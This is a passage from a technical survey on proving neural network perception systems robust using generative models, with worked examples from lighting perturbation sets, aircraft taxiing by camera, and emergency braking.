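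They also trained some latent variables to represent specific changes, such as a rotation or a pair of glasses. When they changed one attribute, the variables for other attributes changed much less than in a model without this training. Using more latent variables made it harder to keep both the images good and the changes distinct.

For AuditAI, Bharadhwaj and colleagues asked people whether generated images looked real. People could not distinguish them from real photographs for changes of up to 62 per cent of the nominal values, measured in pixel space. This is useful evidence that the proof covers realistic pictures. The study doesn't test whether the latent variable for head angle changes only the head angle, because an image can look real and still show a different person.

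AuditAI also uses the latent variables after deployment. The user encodes a new photograph and checks whether the relevant latent variable falls within a range on the classifier's specification sheet. One way to set this range, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues give as an example, is to average the verified limits over the training images and widen the result by one standard deviation. If the proof covers values from −1 to 1 for one image and from 1 to 3 for another, the combined range is −1 to 3. A variant of the first image with the value 2.5 would then pass the check although no proof covers it. A new photograph will usually also differ in its other latent variables, which the proofs held fixed.

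### Coordinates with a physical meaning

A generator can also be trained to take a physical measurement as an input, which avoids having to search for a latent direction and then name it. *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) does this for a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. Given the distance $d$ in metres and the car's yaw angle $\theta$, the generator returns the view from the front camera.

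The researchers collected 10,000 images from the driving simulator AirSim, which supplies the true distance and angle for each. They cropped the images, converted them to black and white and reduced them to 16 by 16 pixels. If $G$ is the generator and $P$ the network that estimates the distance, the property is

$$\text{for every } (d,\theta)\in B:\quad |P(G(d,\theta))-d|<0.25.$$

The correct answer changes with the input, as in the centreline example, and the property covers a range of situations instead of variants of one photograph. Serrano and colleagues call it global correctness "modulo the learned decoder", which makes its dependence on the generator explicit.

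They divided the range into 400 cells, each about 13 centimetres wide and covering 0.6 degrees of yaw. For each cell, a solver called dReal searches for a proof or a counterexample, and the results map where the network is reliable. A counterexample consists of a distance and an angle, so an engineer can place the simulated car there and check whether the network also fails on the simulator's image. An unnamed direction in a space of faces doesn't give the engineer an equivalent position to recreate.

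The labels are good evidence that $d$ controls distance, but they don't guarantee that the generated image is correct. On a standard measure of similarity, where 1 means identical, the generated images scored an average of 0.823 against the simulator's. This is only an average, like the scores for the splat scenes, and the simulator only approximates a real road.

Real lane markings vary in ways that distance and yaw cannot describe. In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues put gaps of different widths in the line and added a latent variable to represent them. The simulator labels distance and yaw but not this variable, so someone has to inspect the images to find out what it changes.

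## Perturbation sets learned from pairs of photographs

When a generator learns from single photographs, someone has to work out afterwards what each latent variable changes, and training on pairs avoids part of this work. If two photographs show the same room under different lamps, they differ only in the light, so a model that learns to turn one into the other learns changes of light. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses pairs to define perturbation sets for changes that have no convenient formula. For example, a shadow can move between the two photographs in a pair, a change that the lighting formulas described earlier cannot reproduce.

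### From pairs to a set

Their model is a conditional variational autoencoder, a VAE whose decoder receives the original photograph as well as a code. Let $x$ be the original and $\tilde x$ the changed version. During training, the encoder sees both images and returns a normal distribution of codes that describe the change, with mean $\mu(x,\tilde x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x,\tilde x)$. A third network, the prior network, sees only $x$ and returns a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. The decoder $g$ takes $x$ and a code $z$ from the encoder's distribution $q$ and tries to reproduce $\tilde x$. Training maximises

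$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(\tilde x\mid z,x)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,\tilde x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reproduction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises differences between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's. The two distributions should be close because a new photograph comes without a changed version, so plausible codes for it can come only from the prior network.

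The perturbation set contains every image that the decoder produces from a code within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the prior's centre, measured in standard deviations:

$$S(x)=\{\,g(\mu(x)+\sigma(x)u,\;x)\;:\;\|u\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}.$$

The decoder can copy the details of the scene from $x$, so it has to model only the change. Wong and Kolter say this avoids the usual blurriness of VAEs. The centre of the set, $u=0$, decodes to a typical changed image, so the set may not contain the original photograph.

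### Two requirements and a theorem

Wong and Kolter require a learned set to have two properties. The necessary subset property says that the set must contain a close approximation of each real changed image:

$$\text{there is an } x'\in S(x)\text{ with } d(x',\tilde x)\le\delta,$$

where $d$ is a distance between images. The set of all possible images would also pass this test. The sufficient likelihood property adds that real changed images must be probable enough when codes are drawn at random from within the radius:

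$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[p(\tilde x\mid u,x)\big]\ge\lambda.$$

A model that spread its probability over all possible images would leave too little for the real ones.

Their main theorem links the necessary subset property to training. Suppose that, for one pair, codes from the encoder's distribution decode to images with an average squared error of 0.01. Let $r$ be the radius that contains half the probability of a standard normal distribution. Then at least one code within $r$ of the encoder's centre has an error of at most 0.02, because otherwise that half alone would push the average above 0.01. The divergence limits how far the encoder's distribution can be from the prior's, so the same code also lies within

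$$\epsilon = Br+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i}$$

of the prior's centre. Here $K_i$ limits the divergence in latent variable $i$, and $B$ is a factor of at least 1 that grows with these limits. A second theorem bounds the average error of random images from the set, but this bound grows exponentially with the $K_i$.

The theorems assume that training has made the reconstruction error and the divergence small. They don't guarantee that training will succeed, or that values that are small on the training pairs will also be small on new scenes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states the condition as a bound on the population-level loss, the average over all possible pairs, which can only be estimated from a finite collection of pairs.

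The formula also gives a larger radius than the experiments used. The lighting model has 256 latent variables, so $r$ is about 16. Its average divergence of 65.8 makes the second term about 11.5, and the total is at least 27. Wong and Kolter used a radius of 17, so the support for that set comes from measured errors rather than the formula.

### Choosing the radius

To choose the radius, they encoded pairs that they had kept out of training and took the greatest distance from the prior's centre. If $m_i$ is the centre of the encoder's distribution for pair $i$, and $c_i$ and $s_i$ are the prior network's mean and standard deviation, the radius is

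$$\epsilon=\max_i\left\|\frac{m_i-c_i}{s_i}\right\|_2.$$

The set then includes the encoder's approximation of each of these pairs. Wong and Kolter argue that, for resisting attacks, a set that is too large is generally better than one that is too small.

One unusual pair can determine the radius, though. For lighting, three-quarters of the pairs lay within 8.81, but the farthest was at 17. In 256 dimensions, the larger ball has about $10^{73}$ times the volume of the smaller one, so almost all of the set lies farther out than most of the real examples. When Wong and Kolter searched the full radius for images that fooled a network, the images they found began to show dark shadows that hid objects. It may not be fair to expect the network to give the original answer for such images.

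They measured how well the sets fit on three kinds of change. The first applies known formulas to MNIST digits, so the right set is known in advance. The second consists of 12 software-generated corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, including snow, fog and several kinds of blur, at their highest severity. The third, lighting, is the only one that uses pairs of real photographs, which come from a collection of about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The table gives squared errors per pixel, averaged over test pairs.

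| Change | Radius | Closest image found | Random image | Farthest image found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation, scaling and shifting | 14 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10: 12 corruptions | 28 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Lighting, 125 by 187 pixels | 17 | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

In each case, the closest image in the set is much nearer to the real one than a random member is. But the method works badly for independent pixel noise. When Wong and Kolter tried to learn an L∞ ball on MNIST, the closest images had an error of 0.25 to 0.27, hardly better than the 0.32 for a random one. One of their two models had a latent variable for every pixel, so a shortage of variables does not explain the poor fit.

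### Certificates for corruptions and lighting

Wong and Kolter certified classifiers by randomised smoothing over the codes. For each image, they drew 10,000 random codes, decoded them, and took a vote over the classifier's answers. With the largest noise level, certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 corruptions was 39.4 per cent at a radius of 3.9, which contains half of the encoded pairs, and zero at a radius of 10.2, which contains three-quarters. They had set the noise so that certifying a radius of 10.2 would require all 10,000 answers to agree.

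Corruptions lie at different distances from the centre. A radius of 3.9 mostly captures defocus blur and JPEG compression, and even a radius of 5 leaves out fog, frost and snow. We can therefore learn little about bad weather from the 39.4 per cent figure.

The lighting task was to label each pixel's material, such as fabric or plastic. A network trained on the real lighting variations labelled 45.2 per cent of pixels correctly. With smoothing, accuracy was 30.7 per cent, and certified accuracy was 12.4 per cent at a radius of 7.35. Wong and Kolter describe this as certifying robustness to half of the lighting perturbations, where half refers to encoded pairs from this collection. The certificate covers only about one pixel in eight.

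Like the certificates of Alfarra and colleagues for image deformations, these assume access to the original photograph, which a deployed camera does not supply.

### Proofs through a sigmoid

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, seek deterministic proofs over the same kind of set. They join the decoder to the classifier, as GenProve does, and verify the two as one network. The obstacle is the decoder's last layer. Many image generators end with a sigmoid,

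$$\rho(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}},$$

which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. An MNIST decoder has 784 of them and a CIFAR-10 decoder 3,072.

Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two straight pieces, but a sigmoid is curved, and no finite number of splits makes it straight. GenProve and similar methods assume networks with only straight pieces. Other verifiers could enclose a sigmoid between two lines, but they did this only once, so they could not tighten bounds that were too loose for a proof.

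Wu and colleagues tighten the bounds only where a failed proof shows they are too loose, which is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. For example, if the input to one sigmoid lies between 0 and 4, its output rises from 0.50 to 0.98, and the straight line between the curve's endpoints is a valid lower bound. The verifier might then report a counterexample in which the input is 2 and the output is 0.75. The bound allows this because the line is at 0.74 when the input is 2, but the sigmoid's true output there is 0.88, so the counterexample is spurious.

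The program then replaces the line with two segments that meet on the curve at (2, 0.88). The new bound excludes the false value without excluding any true one, so the method remains sound. The bound has a single bend, so a verifier can handle it like a ReLU. The program tries the proof again and repeats these steps until it finds a proof or a real counterexample, or runs out of time. It adds at most 30 of these bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round. When Wu and colleagues instead gave every sigmoid extra segments from the start, the verifier could prove only smaller radii within its time limit.

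Refinement increased the average provable radius by 5 to 13 per cent compared with a branch-and-bound search that kept the original lines. The gain was larger for one network in an existing test with ordinary pixel noise, where the number of proofs rose from 57 to 96 out of 99.

The next table gives the number of images, out of 100 that the classifier labelled correctly, for which Wu and colleagues proved robustness within 20 minutes.

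| Change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST: rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST: shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10: fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10: Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

The radii are very small. With eight latent variables, a radius of 0.5 contains only about one in 100,000 of the codes that the prior distribution would produce. Unlike Wong and Kolter, Wu and colleagues don't relate the radii to encoded pairs, so the figures don't translate into degrees of rotation or densities of fog. Despite the paper's title, software produced all the changed images. Several of the changes, such as rotation, have exact formulas that a verifier could use directly.

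The proofs reveal differences that ordinary testing misses. For sheared digits, two training methods gave nearly the same accuracy on generated images, 78.7 and 79.5 per cent. At a radius of 0.1, the verifier proved 37.0 per cent of images robust with the first method and 73.8 per cent with the second. Some of that gap may come from looser bounds on the first network. These tests considered one wrong label at a time, and all the networks were far smaller than a ResNet.

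### Testing the set on new pairs

The main advantage of learning from pairs is that anyone can test the resulting set. An engineer can photograph a new scene before and after a change, search the set for the closest match to the second picture, and measure the remaining difference. The study of runway images in the next section reports a related measure, recall.

The average error in this test doesn't show how much the error varies between pairs. The lighting model's average of 0.006 could mean that every pair has an error of 0.006, or that 99 pairs in 100 match perfectly and one has an error of 0.6. The largest error and the share of pairs within a stated tolerance would be more useful for a safety case.

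A set with a low average error can also contain bad images. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error function that is zero except for a narrow spike. If the spike is 100 high and 0.0002 wide, the average error over a normal distribution is below 0.01. Training on averages cannot rule out a few codes that decode to nonsense, and a verifier could return one of them as a counterexample. Wu and colleagues suggest that people inspect the counterexamples to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault, but inspection can't reveal a real condition that the generator never produces.

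Held-out pairs from the same collection also provide little evidence about changes that the collection lacks. A model that has learned from 25 lighting conditions may reproduce them well in new scenes but still reproduce headlights or a low sun poorly. Wong and Kolter tested their classifiers on three corruptions that they had left out of training. At the largest noise level, the smoothed classifier's accuracy was 65.0 per cent on these corruptions, against 84.7 per cent on those used in training. Wong and Kolter did not report how closely the learned set could approximate the new corruptions.

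Collecting the pairs may be harder than training the model. On MNIST, one changed copy of each digit worked about as well as an unlimited supply of copies, so the number of copies per image may matter less than the range of conditions. But photographing the same street in sunshine and in snow means returning months later, when the parked cars have moved and the trees have lost their leaves. The model would then learn these differences as part of the change from sunshine to snow.

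### Later work

Sigmoids are now less of an obstacle to verification. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) presents GenBaB, which splits the input range of a curved function, such as a sigmoid, at points from a precomputed table and bounds each part separately. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the international verification competition in 2023 and 2024.

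Generators have also become competition problems. Ladner and colleagues describe one set in which a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, in images of up to 64 by 64 pixels. A second network estimates the distance from the generated image, and the verifier checks that the estimate matches the requested distance. A proof establishes that the two networks agree, but networks trained together could share an error about real vehicles.

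Hanspal and Lomuscio cite Wong and Kolter's theorem to support their own latent sets, but the theorem applies to a model trained on pairs of images, and their model encodes single images. For changes that software can already produce, *GSmooth* trains its surrogate on a stated severity instead of an unnamed code, and it bounds the effect of the surrogate's error.

Researchers continue to study learned models of weather, but often without proving that classifiers are robust to the changes these models produce. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares learned models of snow and rain with hand-written image changes for training traffic-sign classifiers. It measures the classifiers' accuracy and how well their confidence matches their accuracy, but does not certify their robustness.

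## An aircraft taxiing by camera: proofs over generated runway images

Most of the proofs described so far check a network's answer to one image at a time. A vehicle that steers by camera works in a closed loop, in which each image leads to an action that changes the vehicle's position, and so changes the next image. An error on one image may be harmless, because the network can correct it on the next, but errors can also add up until the vehicle leaves the road. Katz, Corso and colleagues proved properties of a whole loop for a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021).

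### The steering system

A camera on the aircraft's right wing faces forward along the runway. From each image, a neural network estimates two numbers. One is the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centreline in metres, and the other is its heading error $\theta$, the angle in degrees between its direction and the centreline. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle in degrees:

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta,$$

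where the hats mark the network's estimates. Engineers call this a proportional controller, because each term is proportional to an error.

Positions and angles to the right are positive. If the aircraft is 5 metres to the right of the centreline and parallel to it, the rule gives a steering angle of 3.7 degrees to the left. When the aircraft is 2 metres to the right and pointing 3.4 degrees to the left, the two terms cancel and the aircraft goes straight towards the line.

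In the simple physical model, the aircraft moves at 5 metres per second, with 5 metres between its front and back wheels, and the runway extends 10 metres to either side of the centreline. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024), the model updates the aircraft's position every 0.05 seconds, but the network sets a new steering angle only once a second.

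Simulator tests had already suggested the controller works. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes 400 runs, 100 in each of four cloud conditions, at random times between 9 am and 3 pm. The aircraft started up to 5 metres off the centreline and pointed up to 20 degrees away from it. After 20 seconds it was never more than about a metre from the line, and its heading error was always below 2 degrees. But according to the same paper, real taxiways have skid marks, puddles and paint spots.

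### Replacing the camera with a generator

Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 colour images from the flight simulator X-Plane, each with a known position and heading. They cropped the 200-by-360-pixel images, converted them to grey and reduced them to 8 by 16 pixels, which cuts the number of values per image from 216,000 to 128. The steering network receives these small images as its input, so the reduction is part of the system under test and adds no error to the proof.

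They then trained a conditional GAN, whose generator generates an image from a description, here the aircraft's position and heading. The generator also receives two latent variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, because frames with the same position and heading can still differ, for example in how far along the runway the aircraft is.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) first trained a convolutional generator with 2.76 million parameters. To make verification easier, they then trained a plain ReLU network with 232,000 parameters to reproduce its images, a technique known as distillation. The smaller network lost little accuracy. When they compared both generators' images with simulator frames kept out of training, the large generator scored 0.855 and the small one 0.849 on a similarity measure that equals 1 for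 identical images.

Joining the small generator to the steering network gives a single network with eight layers and only four inputs, $p$, $\theta$, $z_1$ and $z_2$, so a verifier can cover a range of aircraft positions instead of a set of 128-pixel images. Serrano and colleagues used the same idea for a car's distance from a lane marking, but they checked only the network's estimates. Katz and colleagues also tracked how the aircraft moves in response to the estimates.

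### One cell, one second

They divided the possible positions and headings into a 128-by-128 grid of 16,384 cells. In the version that Cai and colleagues describe, the grid covers 11 metres to either side of the centreline and headings of up to 30 degrees either way, so each cell spans about 17 centimetres and 0.47 degrees. For each cell, a verifier computes the lowest and highest steering angles over every position and heading in the cell and every permitted pair of latent values.

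The next step is to work out where the aircraft could be one second later. With the steering fixed at $\phi$, and all angles in radians, the new state is

$$\theta' = \theta + \tan\phi,\qquad p' = p + 0.25\sum_{j=0}^{19}\sin\!\Big(\theta+\frac{j}{20}\tan\phi\Big).$$

Each of the 20 terms is one update of 0.05 seconds, during which the aircraft travels 0.25 metres. Over the relevant range of angles, both results increase with the starting position, the starting heading and the steering angle, so the lowest and highest inputs give their lowest and highest values.

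In one cell, the aircraft is between 5.50 and 5.67 metres to the right and its heading error is between 0 and 0.47 degrees. With perfect estimates, the steering angle would lie between −4.40 and −4.07 degrees. Suppose the verifier finds that, allowing for the network's errors on all the generated images, the angle lies between −5.0 and −3.5 degrees.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 5.50 m | 5.67 m |
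| Starting heading error | 0° | 0.47° |
| Steering angle | −5.0° | −3.5° |
| Heading error after one second | −5.01° | −3.04° |
| Position after one second | 5.29 m | 5.57 m |

The new range of positions overlaps three columns of the grid and the new range of headings overlaps five rows. The program therefore records 15 cells as possible successors.

This is an over-approximation for several reasons. For example, the box includes a position of 5.57 metres with a heading of −5.01 degrees, which no aircraft from this cell can reach. To reach that heading, an aircraft has to start parallel to the runway and steer at the full −5.0 degrees throughout, which brings it to 5.46 metres at most. The method also pairs every steering angle with every position in the cell, although the network tends to steer harder when the aircraft is farther out. Finally, the box has the area of fewer than seven cells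 but touches 15, and the next step starts from all 15 in full.

The errors grow with each step. Cai and colleagues followed one cell with this method and counted 18 successors after one second and 55 after two. With a more precise verifier, described in the next section, they reduced the two-second count to 25.

### From one second to the whole journey

Once the program has a list of successors for every cell, it can analyze any length of time by following the lists, without using the neural network again.

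The first property is that the aircraft never leaves the runway. To prove it, Katz and colleagues used backward reachability, which works back from failures to the states that could lead to them. The program marks every cell more than 10 metres from the centreline as unsafe. It then marks each cell that has at least one unsafe successor, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. If the aircraft starts in an unmarked cell, no sequence of generated images can lead it off the runway, however long it taxis. A marked cell may still be safe, since its unsafe successor may exist only because of the over-approximation.

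The second property is that the controller steers the aircraft to the centreline, which the program checks using forward reachability. It starts with all cells within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading, and at each one-second step it replaces this set with the successors of its cells. If the set stops changing, the aircraft stays within it from then on.

Katz and colleagues found a region of the runway from which the aircraft is guaranteed to stay on it, and proved that an aircraft from the starting set ends up near the centreline within 16 seconds. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) repeated the safety calculation with slightly different tools and could guarantee safety for 90 per cent of the cells. The states they could not prove safe included those near the edge with a large heading error.

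The figure of 16 seconds is less certain than the convergence. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues give 20 seconds for the original calculation, and when Cai and colleagues reran the method, the set took 22 seconds to stop changing. By then it contained 661 cells, or 4 per cent of the grid. With the more precise verifier, the final set had 240 cells, which means that much of the remaining spread came from the method rather than the aircraft.

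The result also depends on the controller acting only once a second. A faster controller normally steers better but is harder to verify, because the program rounds its results outwards to whole cells at every step. At 100 steps per second, the aircraft moves sideways by at most 2.5 centimetres per step, while the calculated set can spread by a whole cell of 17 centimetres. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues verified 76 per cent of the cells at 10 steps per second and none at 100. This drop reflects a limitation of the proof and doesn't show that the faster controller is dangerous.

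The proof covers more cases than it needs to, because the latent variables can take any permitted values at each step, independently of the previous ones. It therefore includes sequences in which the runway's appearance changes abruptly every second, always in the way that is worst for the controller. Successive frames of a real runway are much more alike.

### Which runway images the generator leaves out

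The guarantee holds for the images that the generator can produce. To find out whether these include the simulator's images, Katz and colleagues measured the generator's recall. For each training image $x$, they recorded the distance to the nearest generated image:

$$r(x) = \min_{\hat x}\ \|x-\hat x\|,$$

where $\hat x$ ranges over the generated images. If the distance is small for every training image, the generator covers its training data well. Wong and Kolter used a similar test for learned perturbation sets, though they applied it to pairs that they had kept out of training.

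The measure revealed mode collapse, a common failure of GANs in which the generator produces only some of the kinds of image in its training data. The network that scores images during training can penalise the generator only for the images it produces, so each generated image can look right even when a whole group of real ones is missing.

For example, suppose a painted mark brightens four of the 128 pixels by 0.5 in half of the frames from one position. A generator that never draws the mark could still reproduce the other half perfectly. The recall distance would be 0 for the frames without the mark and 1 for those with it. If the mark made the steering network's position estimate wrong by 3 metres, the proof would still succeed, because the set would contain no images with the mark.

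For this purpose, the nearest generated image also needs to have the right position and heading. Suppose a frame is taken 3 metres from the centreline, and its closest match is an image that the generator draws for 4 metres. The two may look alike, but the verifier considers the generated image only when the aircraft is 4 metres out, so the verification would not show what the network does with such an image at 3 metres.

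Recall on the training images also reveals little about new ones. Akinwande and colleagues compared generators on new frames and found room for improvement. Their own generator scored 0.904 for similarity, while the small GAN, with almost the same number of parameters, scored 0.849. These scores are again only averages.

### Two choices that shaped the specification

The generator's two latent variables originally ranged from −1 to 1. The first verification results revealed artefacts in some of the generated images, and Katz and colleagues narrowed the range to between −0.8 and 0.8 for their final results. This removed 36 per cent of the possible combinations.

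Such a cut makes sense because the camera would not see an artefact of the generator, so a failure on one is not evidence about the aircraft. Finding these images is also useful, because a verifier searches the whole latent range and can find flaws that a few sample images would miss.

The cut removes every image in the outer part of the range, including any good ones. If the only close match to some real frame lies at $z_1 = 0.9$, the frame loses its match and the recall distance increases. Narrowing the range can worsen recall but never improve it, so it makes sense to measure recall again after the cut. Another concern is that the researchers changed the set after seeing which images caused trouble for the proof. Someone who does not know the steering network's answers could instead inspect the images and choose the range, which would keep that choice separate from the proof.

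Nobody can say what the change from 1 to 0.8 means on the runway. Akinwande and colleagues object that the noise variables of a GAN have no direct physical meaning, so a box of latent values corresponds to no clear range of conditions. An engineer who can check whether an aircraft will stay within 10 metres of a centreline has no similar way to check whether tomorrow's light will stay within the 0.8 bound.

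The other choice was to take all the training images from one 200-metre stretch of runway. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft covers this stretch in 40 seconds. That is long enough for it to converge on the centreline, but the claim that it will then stay there indefinitely assumes that the rest of the runway looks the same. Katz and colleagues also left other weather conditions and times of day to later work. The 400 earlier simulator runs covered more of these than the proof did, with four cloud conditions and a range of times.

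### Error probabilities instead of images

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) takes another approach, which needs no generator. It replaces both the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each kind of error. The network is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network with 24 layers that works on full-size colour images. The smaller steering network is modelled on TaxiNet, which *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) tests in a simulator.

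They divided the aircraft's position into five categories, from far left to far right, and its heading into three. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its outputs. The table shows the results for heading.

| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
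| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These frequencies become the probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. At each step, the model draws an estimated position and heading at random according to the table. A simple controller then steers straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves to a new category.

When the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet places it on the centreline with probability 0.842 and to the right of it with probability 0.148. With heading errors included, the controller goes straight with probability 0.61, turns right with probability 0.27 and turns left with probability 0.12. After a right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the centreline and pointing right. The probability that the controller then turns right again is 0.037, and in this model a second turn the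 same way takes the heading past its limit of 35 degrees. Turning left first adds almost nothing to the risk, so the chance of exceeding the limit within two steps is about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1 per cent.

PRISM, a model-checking program, computes such probabilities exactly by summing over all the possible sequences. For 30 steps this took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, because the size of the table doesn't depend on the size of the network or the images.

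Păsăreanu and colleagues also used the model to evaluate a safeguard. From TaxiNet's neuron values, they extracted rules that predict when its estimate is likely to be wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image triggers a rule, the system rejects it and takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The rules rejected 18 per cent of the images. The share of correct headings was 70 per cent across all images and 76 per cent among those that passed. With the new error table, the chance of exceeding the heading limit within two steps falls from about 1 to 0.4 per cent.

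These probabilities are estimates from a finite number of images. For instance, none of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the answer "right", but the true rate could be as high as 0.14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore calculated confidence intervals for the final results as well. This took far more computation, and they could not go beyond four steps within two hours. To reach four, they had to leave out the errors that never occurred in their data.

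The model also assumes that the error at each step is independent of earlier errors. The table gives a probability of 0.304 that TaxiNet mistakes a straight heading for a left one, so the model gives a probability of 0.09 that it does so twice in a row while the aircraft stays straight. But if the cause is a shadow that remains in view, a second error is much more likely after the first. The same applies to the safeguard, since ten photographs of the same puddle may all fail for the same reason. The proof by Katz and colleagues does not rely on independence, because it covers every sequence of generated images, including those in which the network repeats an error.

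Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that there is no proof that the generator is sound, meaning that its images include everything the camera could see. Their own analysis instead assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions don't change over time. The two methods therefore miss different failures. If TaxiNet failed on one frame in a million, testing it on 11,108 images would probably not reveal the failure, but a verifier would find it if the generator could produce that frame. If the failure involved a marking that the generator had never learned to produce, only the tests on recorded images could reveal it.

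An average error rate can also hide conditions in which the network performs poorly. If the network is wrong on 1 per cent of images in sunshine and 20 per cent in rain, and a tenth of the test images show rain, the table will contain an error rate of 2.9 per cent, about a seventh of the actual rate on a wet day. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses this by building a separate error table for each environmental condition.

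## Emergency braking: larger images and more faithful generators

The taxiing proof used grey images of 128 pixels and a controller that acted once a second. Cai and colleagues also set a harder task, in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle and must halt before reaching it. A camera takes 20 frames a second, each 32 by 32 pixels. One network uses each frame to estimate the distance to the stopped vehicle. A second network uses this estimate and the car's true speed to set a braking command $u$ between 0 and 1.

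Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) built the system in the driving simulator CARLA and described it in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. They trained the distance network on images with light rain and studied how to detect rain heavier than any in the training images.

With the constants that Akinwande and colleagues read from the released model, the distance $d$ in metres and the speed $v$ in metres per second change at each step as follows:

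$$d' = d - 0.05\,v,\qquad v' = v - 0.05\,(2.53+5.40\,u).$$

The proof covers distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second, divided into a grid of 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. A cell is safe if the car stops in time from every state in it, whichever images the generator produces.

Under these equations, the car slows by 2.53 metres per second every second even with no braking command. From 15 metres per second, it therefore stops within about 45 metres whatever the networks output, while full braking still takes about 15 metres. Repeating this calculation over the grid gives roughly 3,780 cells that are safe under any command and 3,300 containing states that are unsafe whatever the command. The images can affect the outcome only in the remaining 2,900 or so cells.

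### Why restarting at every step loses precision

The taxiing method rounds its results outwards to whole cells after every step, and at 20 steps a second this rounding can be much larger than the movement in a single step.

In one cell, the car is 59.4 to 60 metres from the obstacle and moving at up to 0.3 metres per second. If the braking command is 0.1, the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step and slows by 0.15 metres per second. It can therefore reach the next cell while its speed is still in the lowest row. The calculation then starts the next step from the whole of that cell, with speeds of up to 0.3 again. After about 100 steps the calculated set reaches the obstacle, although the car would have stopped within about 2 centimetres.

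Cai and colleagues make two changes. The first, composition, adds the equations of motion to the network as a final layer, so the verifier bounds the next state directly and keeps the link between each state and its braking command. The second, unrolling, joins several steps into one larger network. If $G$ is the generator, $C$ the two driving networks and $D$ the equations of motion, two steps from the state $x_0$ are

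$$x_1=D\big(x_0,\,C(G(x_0,z_0))\big),\qquad x_2=D\big(x_1,\,C(G(x_1,z_1))\big).$$

The verifier treats $x_2$ as one function of $x_0$ and the latent variables $z_0$ and $z_1$, and rounds only once. In the example, two steps reduce the speed by 0.31 metres per second, so every car in the cell has stopped. But each extra step adds another copy of all the networks and another set of latent variables, so three steps of the braking system have 14 inputs.

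On the taxiing task, composition alone reduced the final set from 661 cells to 383, and both changes together reduced it to 240. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, only the two-step version could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. However, the computing time rose from 51 hours for one step to 3,955 hours for two.

For braking with grey images, the method proved no cells safe with one step, 384 with two and 2,669 with three. Simulations found collisions in 3,463 cells. Akinwande and colleagues restate these results and count the remaining 3,868 cells as undecided. The next table includes the slower controllers that Cai and colleagues also tried.

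| Images and decisions per second | Proved | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, 20 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey, 10 | 5,739 | 3,521 | 740 |
| Grey, 5 | 6,035 | 3,617 | 348 |
| Colour, 10 | 5,707 | 3,517 | 776 |

The paper's appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 decisions per second, but the percentages in its main text match only the order used here. As in the taxiing studies, a controller that decides less often drives slightly worse but is much easier to verify. Cai and colleagues report no colour result at 20 decisions per second.

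### Settling the grey benchmark

Akinwande and colleagues use the same grey generator and determine whether every cell is safe. They first simulate 5,000 random cases per cell to look for collisions. For the remaining cells, they carry bounds on distance and speed forward without rounding them to the grid, and split a cell where its bounds are too loose. They also use backward reachability from collisions to find the region from which a collision is possible. If the forward bounds have left that region, the car is safe.

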